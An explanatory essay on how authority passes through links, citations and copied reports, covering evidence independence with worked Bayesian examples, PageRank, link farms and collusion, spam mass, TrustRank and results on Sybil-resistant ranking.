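# How authority spreads and is laundered through links, citations and quotations

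## Authority, reliability and independent evidence

Web pages, scientific papers, news reports and intelligence assessments gain standing, or authority, when other people link to them, cite them or repeat them. A search engine can compute authority from links, a hiring committee may judge it by citation counts, and a newspaper reader gets a rough sense of it from the names that keep coming up. Because authority passes from one source to the next, a weak or false claim can gain it when respected sources repeat the claim, either through carelessness or because someone arranged it.

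Suppose that five newspapers report on the same day that the lead in a town's reservoir is above the legal limit. How much their agreement adds to the evidence depends on where each got the story. If five reporters each obtained a separate test of the water, a reader should be a good deal more confident than if one newspaper had printed the claim, but if all five took the story from one news agency, the reader still has only one report.

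Ludwig Wittgenstein compared using a memory to confirm itself to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline, as Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* paraphrases him. Readers often make the same mistake when different newspapers carry copies of one report, because the different names make the copies look independent.

Copying of this sort is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets and linked 18.9% to a near-copy in another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many matching articles were missing. They then classified 150 of the detected pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same agency story, in 40 the outlets had the same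 owner, and in 22 one outlet had licensed the article. Another 8 pairs came from press releases and 1 from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches on boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing the boilerplate eliminated nearly all the false matches and barely changed the 18.9% figure.

### What the words mean

A source's reliability is how often what it says is true, and its authority is at best a sign of that. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the same distinction for people in *Experts* (2001). An expert in his objective sense has more true beliefs and fewer false ones in some field than most people do, has a substantial stock of truths there, and can work out true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or not. Reputation is useful because the two usually go together, but someone who knows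 nothing about a field can still be a reputational expert in it.

Evidence is what bears on whether a claim is true. In the reservoir story, it is the laboratory's measurement of the water. That measurement is the story's evidence root, meaning the original observation, document or dataset from which a group of reports descends. Readers usually see reports of the root, or reports of those reports, rather than the root itself. To trace a claim back to its root, they need its provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. Reports that repeat one another, or repeat a common original, form a copy group.

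Corroboration is the rise in a claim's probability when a further source agrees and adds information of its own. The sources must be independent, meaning that they gathered their information separately, so that an error in one does not cause an error in the other. Copying is the obvious way to lose independence, but two laboratories that have never spoken can also make the same mistake if both bought a bad batch of the same reagent. Philosophers who write about testimony also distinguish corroboration from authority. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treats trusting a speaker's word as ascribing authority to that speaker, and separates this from agreement among several independent speakers.

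Metales and colleagues are unusually careful to distinguish four properties that are easily confused: similar wording, derivation of one report from another, separate gathering of information, and truth. Their detector measures similarity of wording and uses it to estimate derivation. They do not claim to have established separate gathering or truth. This caution is sensible, because two reporters at the same press conference may independently write similar sentences, while a skilled rewriter can make a copied report look like original work.

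### Chains, fans and loops

Claims commonly spread in three patterns. In a chain, A quotes B, who quotes C. In a fan, many sources repeat one original directly. In a loop, the original source cites its own copies as support. For example, when a reader asks a news agency what its lead story is based on, the agency points to five newspapers that "also reported" it, though they copied it from the agency.

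A claim tends to weaken as it passes from one source to the next. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, drew this point from a rule of English law that let a court accept an attested copy of a record as proof but not a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses to it. Each retelling adds a chance of error through passion, interest, inadvertence or misunderstanding of the earlier writer. Locke was criticizing people who thought old opinions grew stronger with each repetition. "No probability can rise higher than its first original," he wrote. A claim that rests on a single witness is only as reliable as that witness, even if hundreds of people cite it later.

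Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how a report becomes less reliable as it passes from one witness to the next in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If twenty witnesses pass it along and each is reliable nine times in ten, the result is 9/10 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.12. He compared the effect to looking at a light through more and more panes of glass, and thought historians had paid too little attention to it. The figure is the chance that all twenty links held, not the chance that the event happened. A garbled story may be true by luck, and someone who learns that the chain broke should return to whatever they thought before hearing the story. A listener who already had good reason to expect the event therefore loses much less confidence in it than Laplace's figure suggests.

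In a fan of faithful copies, each copy is exactly as reliable as the original, but a reader may mistakenly count the copies as independent evidence. A loop also adds no evidence, and it is worse in one practical respect, because anyone who follows the citations back goes round in a circle and never reaches a measurement.

Authority laundering gives a claim or page unearned standing by passing it through a trusted one. Its varieties have different shapes. Citation laundering, in which writers credit a claim to a respected source that does not support it, works through a chain, and fewer readers check the respected source as the chain gets longer. A link farm, a set of web pages built to point at a page someone wants to promote, forms a fan, often with loops among the pages. A Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to be counted as many parties, also forms a fan. Circular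 reporting, in which one source's information appears to come from several, begins as a fan and sometimes closes into a loop when the information returns to its originator as confirmation. In collusion, separate sources agree on a false claim without copying one another, so tracing who copied whom will not find it. Metales and colleagues leave this as an unsolved problem.

### Three reports, worked through

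In a numerical version of the reservoir example, the reader thinks the claim is as likely true as false before reading anything, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each newspaper is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

A report's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the report would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. If a newspaper prints a claim in 65 of every 100 cases where it is true and in 35 of every 100 where it is false, the ratio is 65/35, or about 1.86. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. A report with a ratio of 1 is worth nothing as evidence because it leaves the odds unchanged.

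| Reports read | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.86 to 1 | 0.65 |
| Three independent | 1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86, about 6.4 to 1 | 0.865 |
| Three copies of one | 1.86 × 1 × 1, still 1.86 to 1 | 0.65 |

The copies get a ratio of 1 because, once the agency's story exists, a newspaper that reprints agency stories without checking will reprint this one just as readily if it is false. The reprint therefore adds no evidence about the water. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built the test cases in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (an LLM is a large language model) from reports of exactly this quality. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they are copies. Reports that share only some of their errors fall in between, and a formula for dependent sources can determine how much they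 count.

As for the five newspapers, five independent reports would bring the reader to about 0.96, and five copies leave the reader at 0.65.

The gap between copies and independent reports matters more when the reader starts out sceptical. Shao and colleagues also used worlds in which the claim begins with a probability of one in four. A single report raises that to 0.38, and three copies do the same, but three independent reports raise it to 0.68. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will therefore think the claim is probably true when it is probably false.

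Counting copies as separate evidence is even more misleading when sources disagree. Suppose five newspapers reprint the agency's claim and two others deny it, each based on its own test of the water. If all of them are 65% reliable, counting newspapers gives a net three in favour and a probability of 0.865 that the claim is true, but counting evidence roots gives one in favour and two against, for a probability of 0.35. Goldman likewise argues that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. He would not think that a novice should side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he takes creationists to depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

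### Why people rely on authority

Authority can mislead badly, but John Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that we still need it because nobody can check everything. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some, he doubts that even unlimited time would be enough, since he had struggled with freshman calculus and suspected that he could never understand the case for relativity. He argues that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less rational beliefs.

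Hardwig describes an appeal to authority as a layman having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. On his account, the layman's reasons concern the expert and are not evidence for the claim itself, though he grants that others may dispute this use of the word "evidence". A patient who asks a second doctor about the first adds another link to the chain but still relies on doctors. A chain of appeals supports a claim only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, so a loop of appeals provides no support.

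The arithmetic above, in which a citer adds no evidence, applies only to citers who are as likely to repeat a source's claim when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a citer a non-discriminating reflector. A newspaper that reprints 40% of agency stories, chosen by how much space is left on the page, adds no more evidence than one that reprints them all. It adds evidence only if it is more likely to run a story when the story is true. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, as with a second eyewitness or a second experiment. Or a person may have listened to the first source's reasons, thought of objections that the first had missed, and found that they fail.

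Suppose one of the five newspapers calls the water company before printing the agency's story. If the story is true, the newspaper prints it 90% of the time. If it is false, the call persuades the editor to drop it half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the reader's probability that the story is true from 0.65 to 0.77, almost as much as a second independent report would have. But the printed article may look just like those in the other four newspapers.

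Some rules for combining opinions ignore whether those opinions are independent. Goldman objects to a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in which everyone a person respects to some degree pulls that person's opinion a little further. A guru and a thousand obedient followers would then pull it a thousand and one times, although the followers add no information beyond the guru's.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady replies that Goldman overstates the case. He argues that the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do seem to count in at least one kind of case, where the reader has no idea whether the guru is any good, but the followers chose this guru after looking at the records of several. Although they now agree with the guru automatically, their choice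 is some evidence that the guru tends to be right. This passes Goldman's own test, because such followers are more likely to have gathered around someone whose claims are true. But after the reader has taken their choice into account, their agreement on the next claim adds nothing. The choice is also weak evidence if they picked the guru because everyone else had. PageRank and other methods of ranking web pages by their links are based on the same hope, that people who link to a page have some reason for choosing it.

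### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues from a very large body of text, its training data. When someone types in a question, it writes an answer a few letters or a word at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, which keeps no list of which page each fact came from. Many products therefore add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to the question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually citing them.

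A claim that a thousand sites have reprinted may occur a thousand times in a model's training data, and a search may fetch several of the reprints at once. In the reservoir case, a search might return all five articles under five newspaper names. The agency's name may be on none of them, since newspapers often cut the credit line from agency copy before printing it. Shao and colleagues note that models also combine reports that may share a source when groups of models try to reach a consensus, and when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) keeps a memory as it works.

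## Computing authority from links: PageRank

A search for the reservoir story may match thousands of pages, which a search engine has to put in order. Counting how often each page uses the search words works badly. Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* gives the example of a search for "Harvard" in the 1990s, when more than a million pages used the word and the university's home page was not the one that used it most. A page's owner can also fill it with popular search terms. Links looked harder to fake because other people put them on their own pages.

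In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then at Stanford University, described PageRank, a method of scoring every page on the web from links alone. They built it into a new search engine, Google, which combined the score with the words on and around each page. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the search engine, and *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which they wrote with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, explains the score in more detail.

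### The formula

The PageRank of a page p is

r(p) = a × (sum of r(q)/outlinks(q) over every page q that links to p) + (1 − a)/N

Here outlinks(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages in the collection, and a is the damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85.

Each page that links to p divides its score equally among its links. If q has a score of 0.10 and five links, each link carries 0.02, and p receives 85% of that, or 0.017. The last term, (1 − a)/N, is the same for every page. A page that nobody links to has this score, which is the minimum.

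Brin and Page explain the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who never presses the back button. At each page the surfer has an 85% chance of clicking a random link on that page and a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

The surfer has to jump because of loops. If two pages linked only to each other, a surfer who reached either one would click back and forth forever, and in the calculation the pair would keep collecting score without passing any on. Pages with no outgoing links cause a different problem, because there are no pages to receive their score. The Stanford group left those pages out until it had calculated the other scores.

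Brin and Page's paper contains two slips. Its formula omits the division by N, which makes the scores average one, although Brin and Page say that they add up to one. They also describe the damping factor as the chance of getting bored, when in the formula it is the chance of clicking on a link.

### Four pages, worked through

The definition is circular because each page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it. A computer can still calculate the scores by giving every page the same starting score, then reapplying the formula to the results until they stop changing.

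Suppose the web has only four pages, all about the reservoir. A newspaper links to the water company and to a residents' group. The residents' group and a blog link only to the water company. The water company links only to the newspaper, and no page links to the blog. The minimum score is 0.15/4, or 0.0375. In the first round the water company receives half of the newspaper's score and the full scores of the residents' group and the blog, so its new score is 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25) + 0.0375, or 0.569.

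| Page | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.413 | 0.394 |
| Newspaper | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.291 | 0.373 |
| Residents' group | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.259 | 0.196 |
| Blog | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The scores fluctuate at first and settle after roughly twenty rounds. The newspaper and the residents' group have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores almost twice as much because its link comes from the top-scoring page, which links to nothing else. Scoring a real web takes surprisingly few extra rounds. The Stanford group's calculation took about 52 rounds for 322 million links and about 45 for half as many.

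If the water company were lying about the lead, all four scores would be the same.

In 1976 Pinski and Narin ranked scientific journals in much the same way as PageRank ranks pages, in *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications*. The best-known measure at the time, the impact factor, treated all citations as equal, but they thought a citation from a prestigious journal should count for more than one from a peripheral journal. They added up the citations each journal received, weighting each by the weight of the citing journal, and divided the total by the number of references the journal made. Like Brin and Page, they started with equal weights and repeated the calculation until the weights settled. On citation data from 1973, *Physical Review Letters* had a weight of 3.42 and the *Physical Review* 1.42, compared with 1 for an average journal. Multiplying each journal's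 weight by its number of references gives a score that obeys the PageRank formula with a set to 1, as if a reader followed references forever and never jumped.

### From links to trust

The PageRank paper presents the score as a measure of human interest and attention, but it also suggests that the score can help a user decide whether to trust a site. That takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

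1. Someone who links to a page endorses it.
2. An endorsement counts for more when many others have endorsed the endorser.
3. People give their endorsements separately.
4. So a page with a high score has a lot of separate support from well-supported pages, and a reader has some reason to trust it.

People often link to pages without endorsing them. Kleinberg treats a link as a sign that its author has "conferred authority" on the linked page, but he points out that many links only help readers move around a site and that others are paid advertisements. A blogger who links to a false story to refute it still raises the story's score, because PageRank does not use the words around a link.

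Sometimes the owner of a page did not make a link on it. By 2005 spammers were using programs that visited blogs at random and left comments linking to the page they wanted to promote, as Mishne, Carmel and Lempel describe in Davison's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005). Yahoo, MSN Search and Google had just announced a remedy, a mark called "nofollow" that tells a search engine not to count a link. Critics can also put this mark on links to pages they are attacking, but only if they know about it and bother to use it.

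People also use pages that they don't link to. When the Stanford group compared PageRank with records of the pages people visited, pornographic sites had heavy use but low scores, which the group attributed to people not wanting to link to them. Rivals also avoid linking to one another. Kleinberg noticed that the home pages of car makers and search engines, though among the main authorities on their subjects, did not link to their competitors.

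He dealt with this by giving each page an authority score and a hub score. A good authority is a page that many good hubs link to, and a good hub is a page that links to many good authorities. His method takes the top 200 results of an ordinary text search and adds the pages they link to and some of the pages that link to them, about 1,000 to 5,000 pages in all. It sets each page's authority score to the sum of the hub scores of the pages linking to it, then sets each hub score to the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Repeating these two steps about twenty times is enough. Starting from Honda's home page, the method ranked Toyota, Honda and Ford at the top, because the same pages link to all three. This is co-citation, where a third party citing two sources together suggests that they are related.

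Kleinberg's method also gives each page two scores, an authority score for being worth reading and a hub score for linking to good pages. PageRank uses one number for both. A hub score is easy to inflate, because anyone can make a page that links to all the leading authorities on a subject and also to a page of their own.

It makes some sense to trust links more when they come from well-linked pages. Brin and Page argue that Yahoo's home page would be unlikely to link to a low-quality page, which is plausible for a site whose editors choose the links. But many pages have high scores because they were early or already famous. People can only link to pages they have found, and a search engine that ranks by links mostly shows them pages that already have many.

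Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López, in Davison's volume, used a simple model of the web in which four out of five links go to pages picked in proportion to the links they already have, and the rest go to pages picked at random. Quality plays no part in the model, yet with suitable settings it reproduces the very unequal distribution of links and PageRank on the real web. The model shows that a few pages could have enormous scores even if nobody had judged any page, though it does not prove that people link in this way.

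PageRank adds up the contributions from links and has no term for whether two links came from the same person, so it assumes that people endorse pages separately. Pinski and Narin acknowledged a similar assumption, writing that any measure based on citations assumes a free flow of citations, and that a journal which restricted references to other journals would distort it. Kleinberg noticed that every page on a site may carry the same link, such as a credit to the web designer, and suggested letting only four to eight pages from any one domain count towards a given page. This treats each domain as a group of pages that may copy the same link, but a spammer can get around the limit by registering more domains.

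"The PageRank Citation Ranking" warned that a simple program could create huge numbers of pages and inflate citation counts. It also called some versions of PageRank "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", because to rank highly a page would need a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones, and buying links costs money. The claim is reasonable for the versions it described, in which the surfer jumps only to a chosen page or two, so a spammer's own pages receive nothing from the jumps. In the ordinary version, the surfer may jump to any page, including a spammer's, so all pages have some score "simply because they exist".

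### How a link farm works

Suppose a spammer owns a target page and k helper pages. Each helper links only to the target, the target links to every helper, and no other page links to any of them. Let b be the minimum score, (1 − a)/N, and let t and h be the scores of the target and of each helper.

The target divides its score among the k helpers, so each helper has

h = a × t/k + b

The target receives a × h from each of the k helpers, so

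t = a × k × h + b

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = a²t + akb + b, and therefore

t = b(1 + ak)/(1 − a²)

With a at 0.85 and 1,000 helpers, 1 + ak is 851 and 1 − a² is 0.2775, so the target's score is about 3,067 times the minimum. If the target linked to outside pages instead of its helpers, its score would be only 851 times the minimum, so linking back multiplies the score by 1/0.2775, or about 3.6. Of any score that reaches the target, 85% goes on to the helpers and 85% of that returns, so each round trip brings back about 72% of the previous amount. The sum 1 + 0.72 + 0.52 + ... comes to about 3.6.

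Each helper adds about 3.06 times the minimum score, no matter how many there already are. By contrast, the reprints of the agency's reservoir story added no evidence. The farm is a Sybil attack because one person made all thousand helpers and PageRank counts them as a thousand endorsers.

The average page has a score of 1/N, so the farm's target has about 460 times the average. In July 1996, Netscape's software download page had the highest PageRank in the Stanford collection, at 11,589 times the average. According to the formula, a spammer could have matched that score with about 25,000 helper pages.

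Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* that a spammer with a fixed number of helper pages maximizes the target's score when the helpers link only to the target, the target links only to helpers, and all links the spammer gets from outside point to the target. The loop between the target and its helpers also multiplies the score from outside links. A spammer's comment on a popular blog can give the target about three times the score that the comment's link carries, which is one reason to combine comment spam with a link farm.

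Two spammers can gain more by working together. If their target pages link to each other and drop the links back to their helpers, less of the score is wasted on helper pages. With 1,000 helpers each, both targets rise from about 460 times the average score to about 850. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also modelled ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 helpers each. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest farm gained most. When the targets formed a ring, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone.

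Spammers were already using such farms successfully. Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin, cited by Baeza-Yates and colleagues, examined 100 million pages and found that 11 of the top 20 by PageRank were pornographic. In all 11 cases, the owner had used links to pass the minimum scores of many pages to one page. Six years earlier, the Stanford group had found that pornographic sites had low PageRanks because nobody wanted to link to them.

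### Collusion among ordinary sites

Real sites can also raise their scores by linking to one another. Baeza-Yates and colleagues calculated how much a group's total score rises when its members link only among themselves. A group with almost no links from outside can multiply its score by up to about 6.7 (1/0.15). If pages elsewhere already send a tenth of their links to the group, it can multiply its score by at most about 4.3, so collusion helps little-known pages more than well-known ones.

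They checked this on an artificial web of about 106,000 pages. They sorted the pages into ten bands with equal total PageRank, picked a group of up to 100 pages from each, and linked every page in a group to all the others. All the pages picked from the lowest band moved into the top 10% of the ranking, while those from the highest bands gained little. Adding half of the possible links worked nearly as well.

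Their test on real data used 310,486 Spanish websites with about 3 million links between them. Some sites already seemed to be colluding, including groups of dozens of sites for a single hotel or travel company, with each site named after a different city. They then took 242 respectable sites from the directory of an agency that certifies website quality, and tried different links among them in a copy of the data.

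| Links among the 242 sites | Average position (0 is the bottom, 1 is the top) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| The links they really had | 0.77 |
| One added central site listing all of them | 0.82 |
| A ring | 0.93 |
| A star | 0.96 |
| Every site to every other | 0.99 |

Adding only a twentieth of the links in the last row, about ten per site, brought the average position to 0.985. The quality of the sites had not changed, so the whole gain came from the linking. Baeza-Yates and colleagues left open whether search engines should accept such links among good sites.

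### Spam mass

Search engines can look for patterns typical of link farms. Programs that build farms often give many pages exactly the same number of links, which is rare elsewhere, but a careful spammer can vary the numbers. Another method looks for groups of pages whose total score is much larger than the score that reaches them from outside. It also flags blogs that often link to one another for good reasons.

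Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina preferred a measure called spam mass. The search engine calculates each page's PageRank twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a surfer who jumps only to pages known to be honest. In the second calculation, a farm's helpers have no minimum score to pass on, so the target keeps only the score from outside links. The relative spam mass is the share of the ordinary score that disappears in the second calculation. For the farm with 1,000 helpers and no outside links, it is 100%.

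They tried this on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, which covered 31 million sites. The method flagged 25,000 of them, and about 95% of those, all but roughly 1,250, were targets of very large farms. The 95% doesn't measure how many farms the method missed, especially smaller ones. The method depends heavily on the list of honest pages, as does TrustRank, which spreads scores out from such a list. An honest site whose links all come from a part of the web missing from the list would also lose most of its score and look like a farm.

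Removing every farm would still leave the problem of the five newspapers. If the agency's story links to a page about the lead, and all five newspapers reprint the story with its link, that page gains five links from honest, well-known sites. PageRank adds up all five, although only the agency's reporter chose the page.

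## Spreading trust from checked sources: TrustRank and its limits

A link farm works because PageRank gives every page a minimum score, including the many pages a spammer has just made. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving that minimum only to pages that a person had checked. All other pages would get their score only through links leading out from the checked ones. A year later, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used the same idea, in the form of a surfer who jumps only to honest pages, to measure spam mass.

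TrustRank is based on the premise that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which its inventors call "approximate isolation". Spammers build pages to fool search engines, so people who make useful pages have little reason to link to those pages. Spammers often link to good pages to make their own look like useful guides, but these links earn the spam pages no trust, since trust flows only from a page to the pages it links to.

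### How the scores spread

A person can check only a small part of the web, so the search engine has to choose a seed set of pages to check. TrustRank chooses them by running PageRank with every link reversed, which gives high scores to pages that link to many pages that in turn link to many others. Trust placed in these pages can therefore spread to many other pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues also considered choosing pages with high ordinary PageRank, which searchers are most likely to see, but reversed PageRank did slightly better on artificial webs.

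A person then looks at the candidates with the highest scores and marks each one good or bad. Finally, the search engine calculates

t(p) = a × (sum of t(q)/outlinks(q) over every page q that links to p) + (1 − a) × d(p)

This is the PageRank formula with d(p) in place of 1/N. If 178 pages pass the check, d(p) is 1/178 for each of them and zero for every other page, so a bored surfer always jumps to a good seed.

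Trust fades with distance because 15% of it disappears at every link. It also fades because a page divides its trust among its links. Gyöngyi and colleagues defend this division by arguing that people choose links more carefully when they include a handful than when they include hundreds.

### Seven pages, worked through

The TrustRank example has four good pages and three bad ones. The owner of page 4, a good page, has been tricked into linking to page 5, a bad one.

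| Page | Kind | Links to | Reversed PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | Good | 3 and 4 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 6 and 7 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | None | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If the person has time to check three pages, they check pages 2, 4 and 5, approve 2 and 4, and reject 5. Pages 2 and 4 each start with half of the fixed share.

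Page 5 still ends up with more trust than page 3. Page 4 has only one outgoing link, so page 5 receives 85% of page 4's score, or 0.13. Page 2 has two outgoing links, so it passes only about 0.08 to page 3. The remaining 0.05 of page 3's score comes from page 6, a bad page that received it from page 5. So more than a third of the trust in page 3, a good page, came through spam.

The person had already checked page 5 and rejected it, but in this calculation a rejection only denies a page its fixed share. The page can still receive trust through links and pass it on. A simpler scheme in the same paper blocks trust from passing through rejected pages. In practice a search engine would probably delete page 5 from its index once a person had identified it as spam, but it could not do the same with a bad page that nobody had checked.

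Page 1 has the opposite problem. It is a good page, but it gets no trust because no page links to it and it was not among the three that the person checked.

### The AltaVista test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried TrustRank on the AltaVista index later used to test spam mass, scoring its 31 million sites rather than its several billion pages. Choosing the seeds was harder than applying a formula, because many of the sites with the highest reversed PageRank were spam. Spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a web catalogue compiled by volunteers, and each copy had the same outgoing links as the original, so it scored just as well as a potential seed.

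To remove the copies, the group took the top 25,000 sites and kept only the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory. One member, Gyöngyi, examined the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. He required each seed to be controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a university, government body or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

For the test, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 bands with equal total scores. The top band had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each band, and Gyöngyi judged these too. Of the 1,000 sites, 252 were empty, missing, duplicates of other sites or impossible for him to judge. Of the remaining 748, 135 were spam.

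They then made 20 TrustRank bands of the same sizes. The top five contained almost no spam, whereas almost 20% of the usable sites in the second PageRank band were spam. Spam sites from that PageRank band fell seven bands on average under TrustRank, and most good sites stayed about where they were.

TrustRank was much less effective in the middle of the ranking. Across the top ten bands, 86% of the usable sites were good, compared with 82% in the whole sample. These figures imply that about 55 of the 135 spam sites were in those ten bands. In the eleventh band, 31% of the sites were spam. A search engine could safely have used TrustRank to recognize the most reputable sites, but a middling score was weak evidence of whether a site was honest.

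Each band also has at most 50 sites, so "almost 20%" of one is fewer than ten. Gyöngyi both chose the seeds and judged the test sites, after watching search engine staff to learn how they spotted spam. If he had misunderstood what counts as spam, the mistake would have affected both the seeds and his judgments, and the two would still have agreed. The group acknowledged the risk of bias and said they could not find an expert at a search company with enough time to do the job.

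About 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they all had a TrustRank of zero and the method could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not think this mattered much, because such sites rank near the bottom of search results anyway. It matters more to someone who reads the score as a measure of reliability. A careful new site that nobody has linked to gets the same zero as a new spam site, and the zero is not evidence that either site is unreliable.

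### Whose seeds

Trust reaches the parts of the web that the seeds link to, so a subject with many seeds has an advantage. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison showed from the formula that a site's TrustRank equals the average of the scores it would get from each subject's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds in each subject. If the seed set has a thousand sports sites and ten on image processing, the score from the sports seeds gets a hundred times the weight. A spammer who fools a few sports sites may then outrank honest sites about image processing.

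To remedy this, they calculated a separate trust score for each subject and added the scores with equal weights. In their small example, one seed belongs to one subject and two belong to another. Under ordinary TrustRank, a page with a direct link from the lone seed gets 0.060, and a page two links away from the other seeds gets 0.085. With equal weights, the scores become 0.173 and 0.152, so the page nearer to a seed scores higher.

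They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, using a search company's list of 3,589 known spam sites. The seeds were 20,005 sites from a Swiss web directory with 20 subjects.

| Method | Known spam sites in the top ten of 20 bands |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with refinements | 33 |

The refinements included using narrower subjects and dropping the less trusted half of the seeds in each. Wu and colleagues tested them on the same spam list, so the figure of 33 spam sites probably makes the refinements look a little better than they are. The gain from grouping seeds by subject is better supported. In ten trials that instead split the seeds at random into groups of the same sizes, the top bands held between 46 and 74 spam sites, compared with 42 when the seeds were grouped by subject.

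They acknowledge that equal weights move spam in small subjects up the rankings. Each seed in those subjects now counts for more, so a spammer who fools one gains more trust.

Adding more seeds did not solve the coverage problem. On a 2001 crawl of 65 million pages, Wu and colleagues started from 194,000 seed pages in the Open Directory, and about 80% of the pages still received no trust.

### What fake pages can gain

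Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of seedless formulas cannot prevent cheating with fake identities. They call a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that pages would swap scores if they swapped places in the pattern. PageRank is symmetric. A score is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating fake identities. They showed that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones such as giving every page the same score. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states a stronger version, in which the result holds even if the cheat can add only one extra identity.

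A proof in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) shows why. Suppose a spammer copies every page and link on the web and does not connect the copy to the original. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of links, which is the same in both halves, so the spammer's half gets half of the total score. In the four-page web about the reservoir, the spammer would create pages for a second water company, newspaper, residents' group and blog, with the same links among them. The real water company's PageRank would fall from 0.394 to 0.197, and the fake one's would also be 0.197.

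Seeds break this symmetry because the copied web contains none and no path of links leads from a seed into it. Every page there therefore has a TrustRank of zero. Fake pages can get trust only if someone links to them from a page that already has some.

A spammer might buy or hack an existing page. Farach-Colton and colleagues consider a ranking in which the surfer always jumps back to one trusted page. They assume that a spammer can create pages for free but has to pay for existing ones. If the spammer takes over a page with score x and points its links at their own pages, a surfer who arrives there stays among the spammer's pages until the next jump. Jumps happen about every 6.7 clicks on average (1/0.15), so the spammer's total score is at most about 6.7x, however many pages they create.

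Fake pages still help a little. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out the best way to cheat several scores of this kind. The best way to cheat PageRank is to add as many fakes as possible, but in the version with one trusted starting point, it is to add exactly one, linked in both directions to the cheater's own page. As in a link farm, the loop multiplies the trust arriving from outside by up to about 3.6. More fakes would not raise the score further, because none of them has a minimum score to contribute.

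Liu and colleagues removed even this gain by scoring each page on the chance that a surfer who starts at the trusted point reaches that page at least once before stopping. Return visits don't raise the score, so there is no reason to create the loop.

Other scores are based on paths from the trusted point. One, based on maximum flow, treats links as pipes of limited capacity and measures how much trust could flow to each page. According to Loiseau, fake pages cannot raise their owner's score under this method, but the owner can still rise in the ranking. This must happen by lowering a rival's score. PathRank ranks pages by the length of their shortest path from the trusted point, and fakes cannot improve the owner's score or position. Fake pages can be reached only through their owner, so they cannot shorten the owner's path. The owner can lengthen the paths only of rivals whose shortest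 path runs through the owner, and those rivals already ranked lower.

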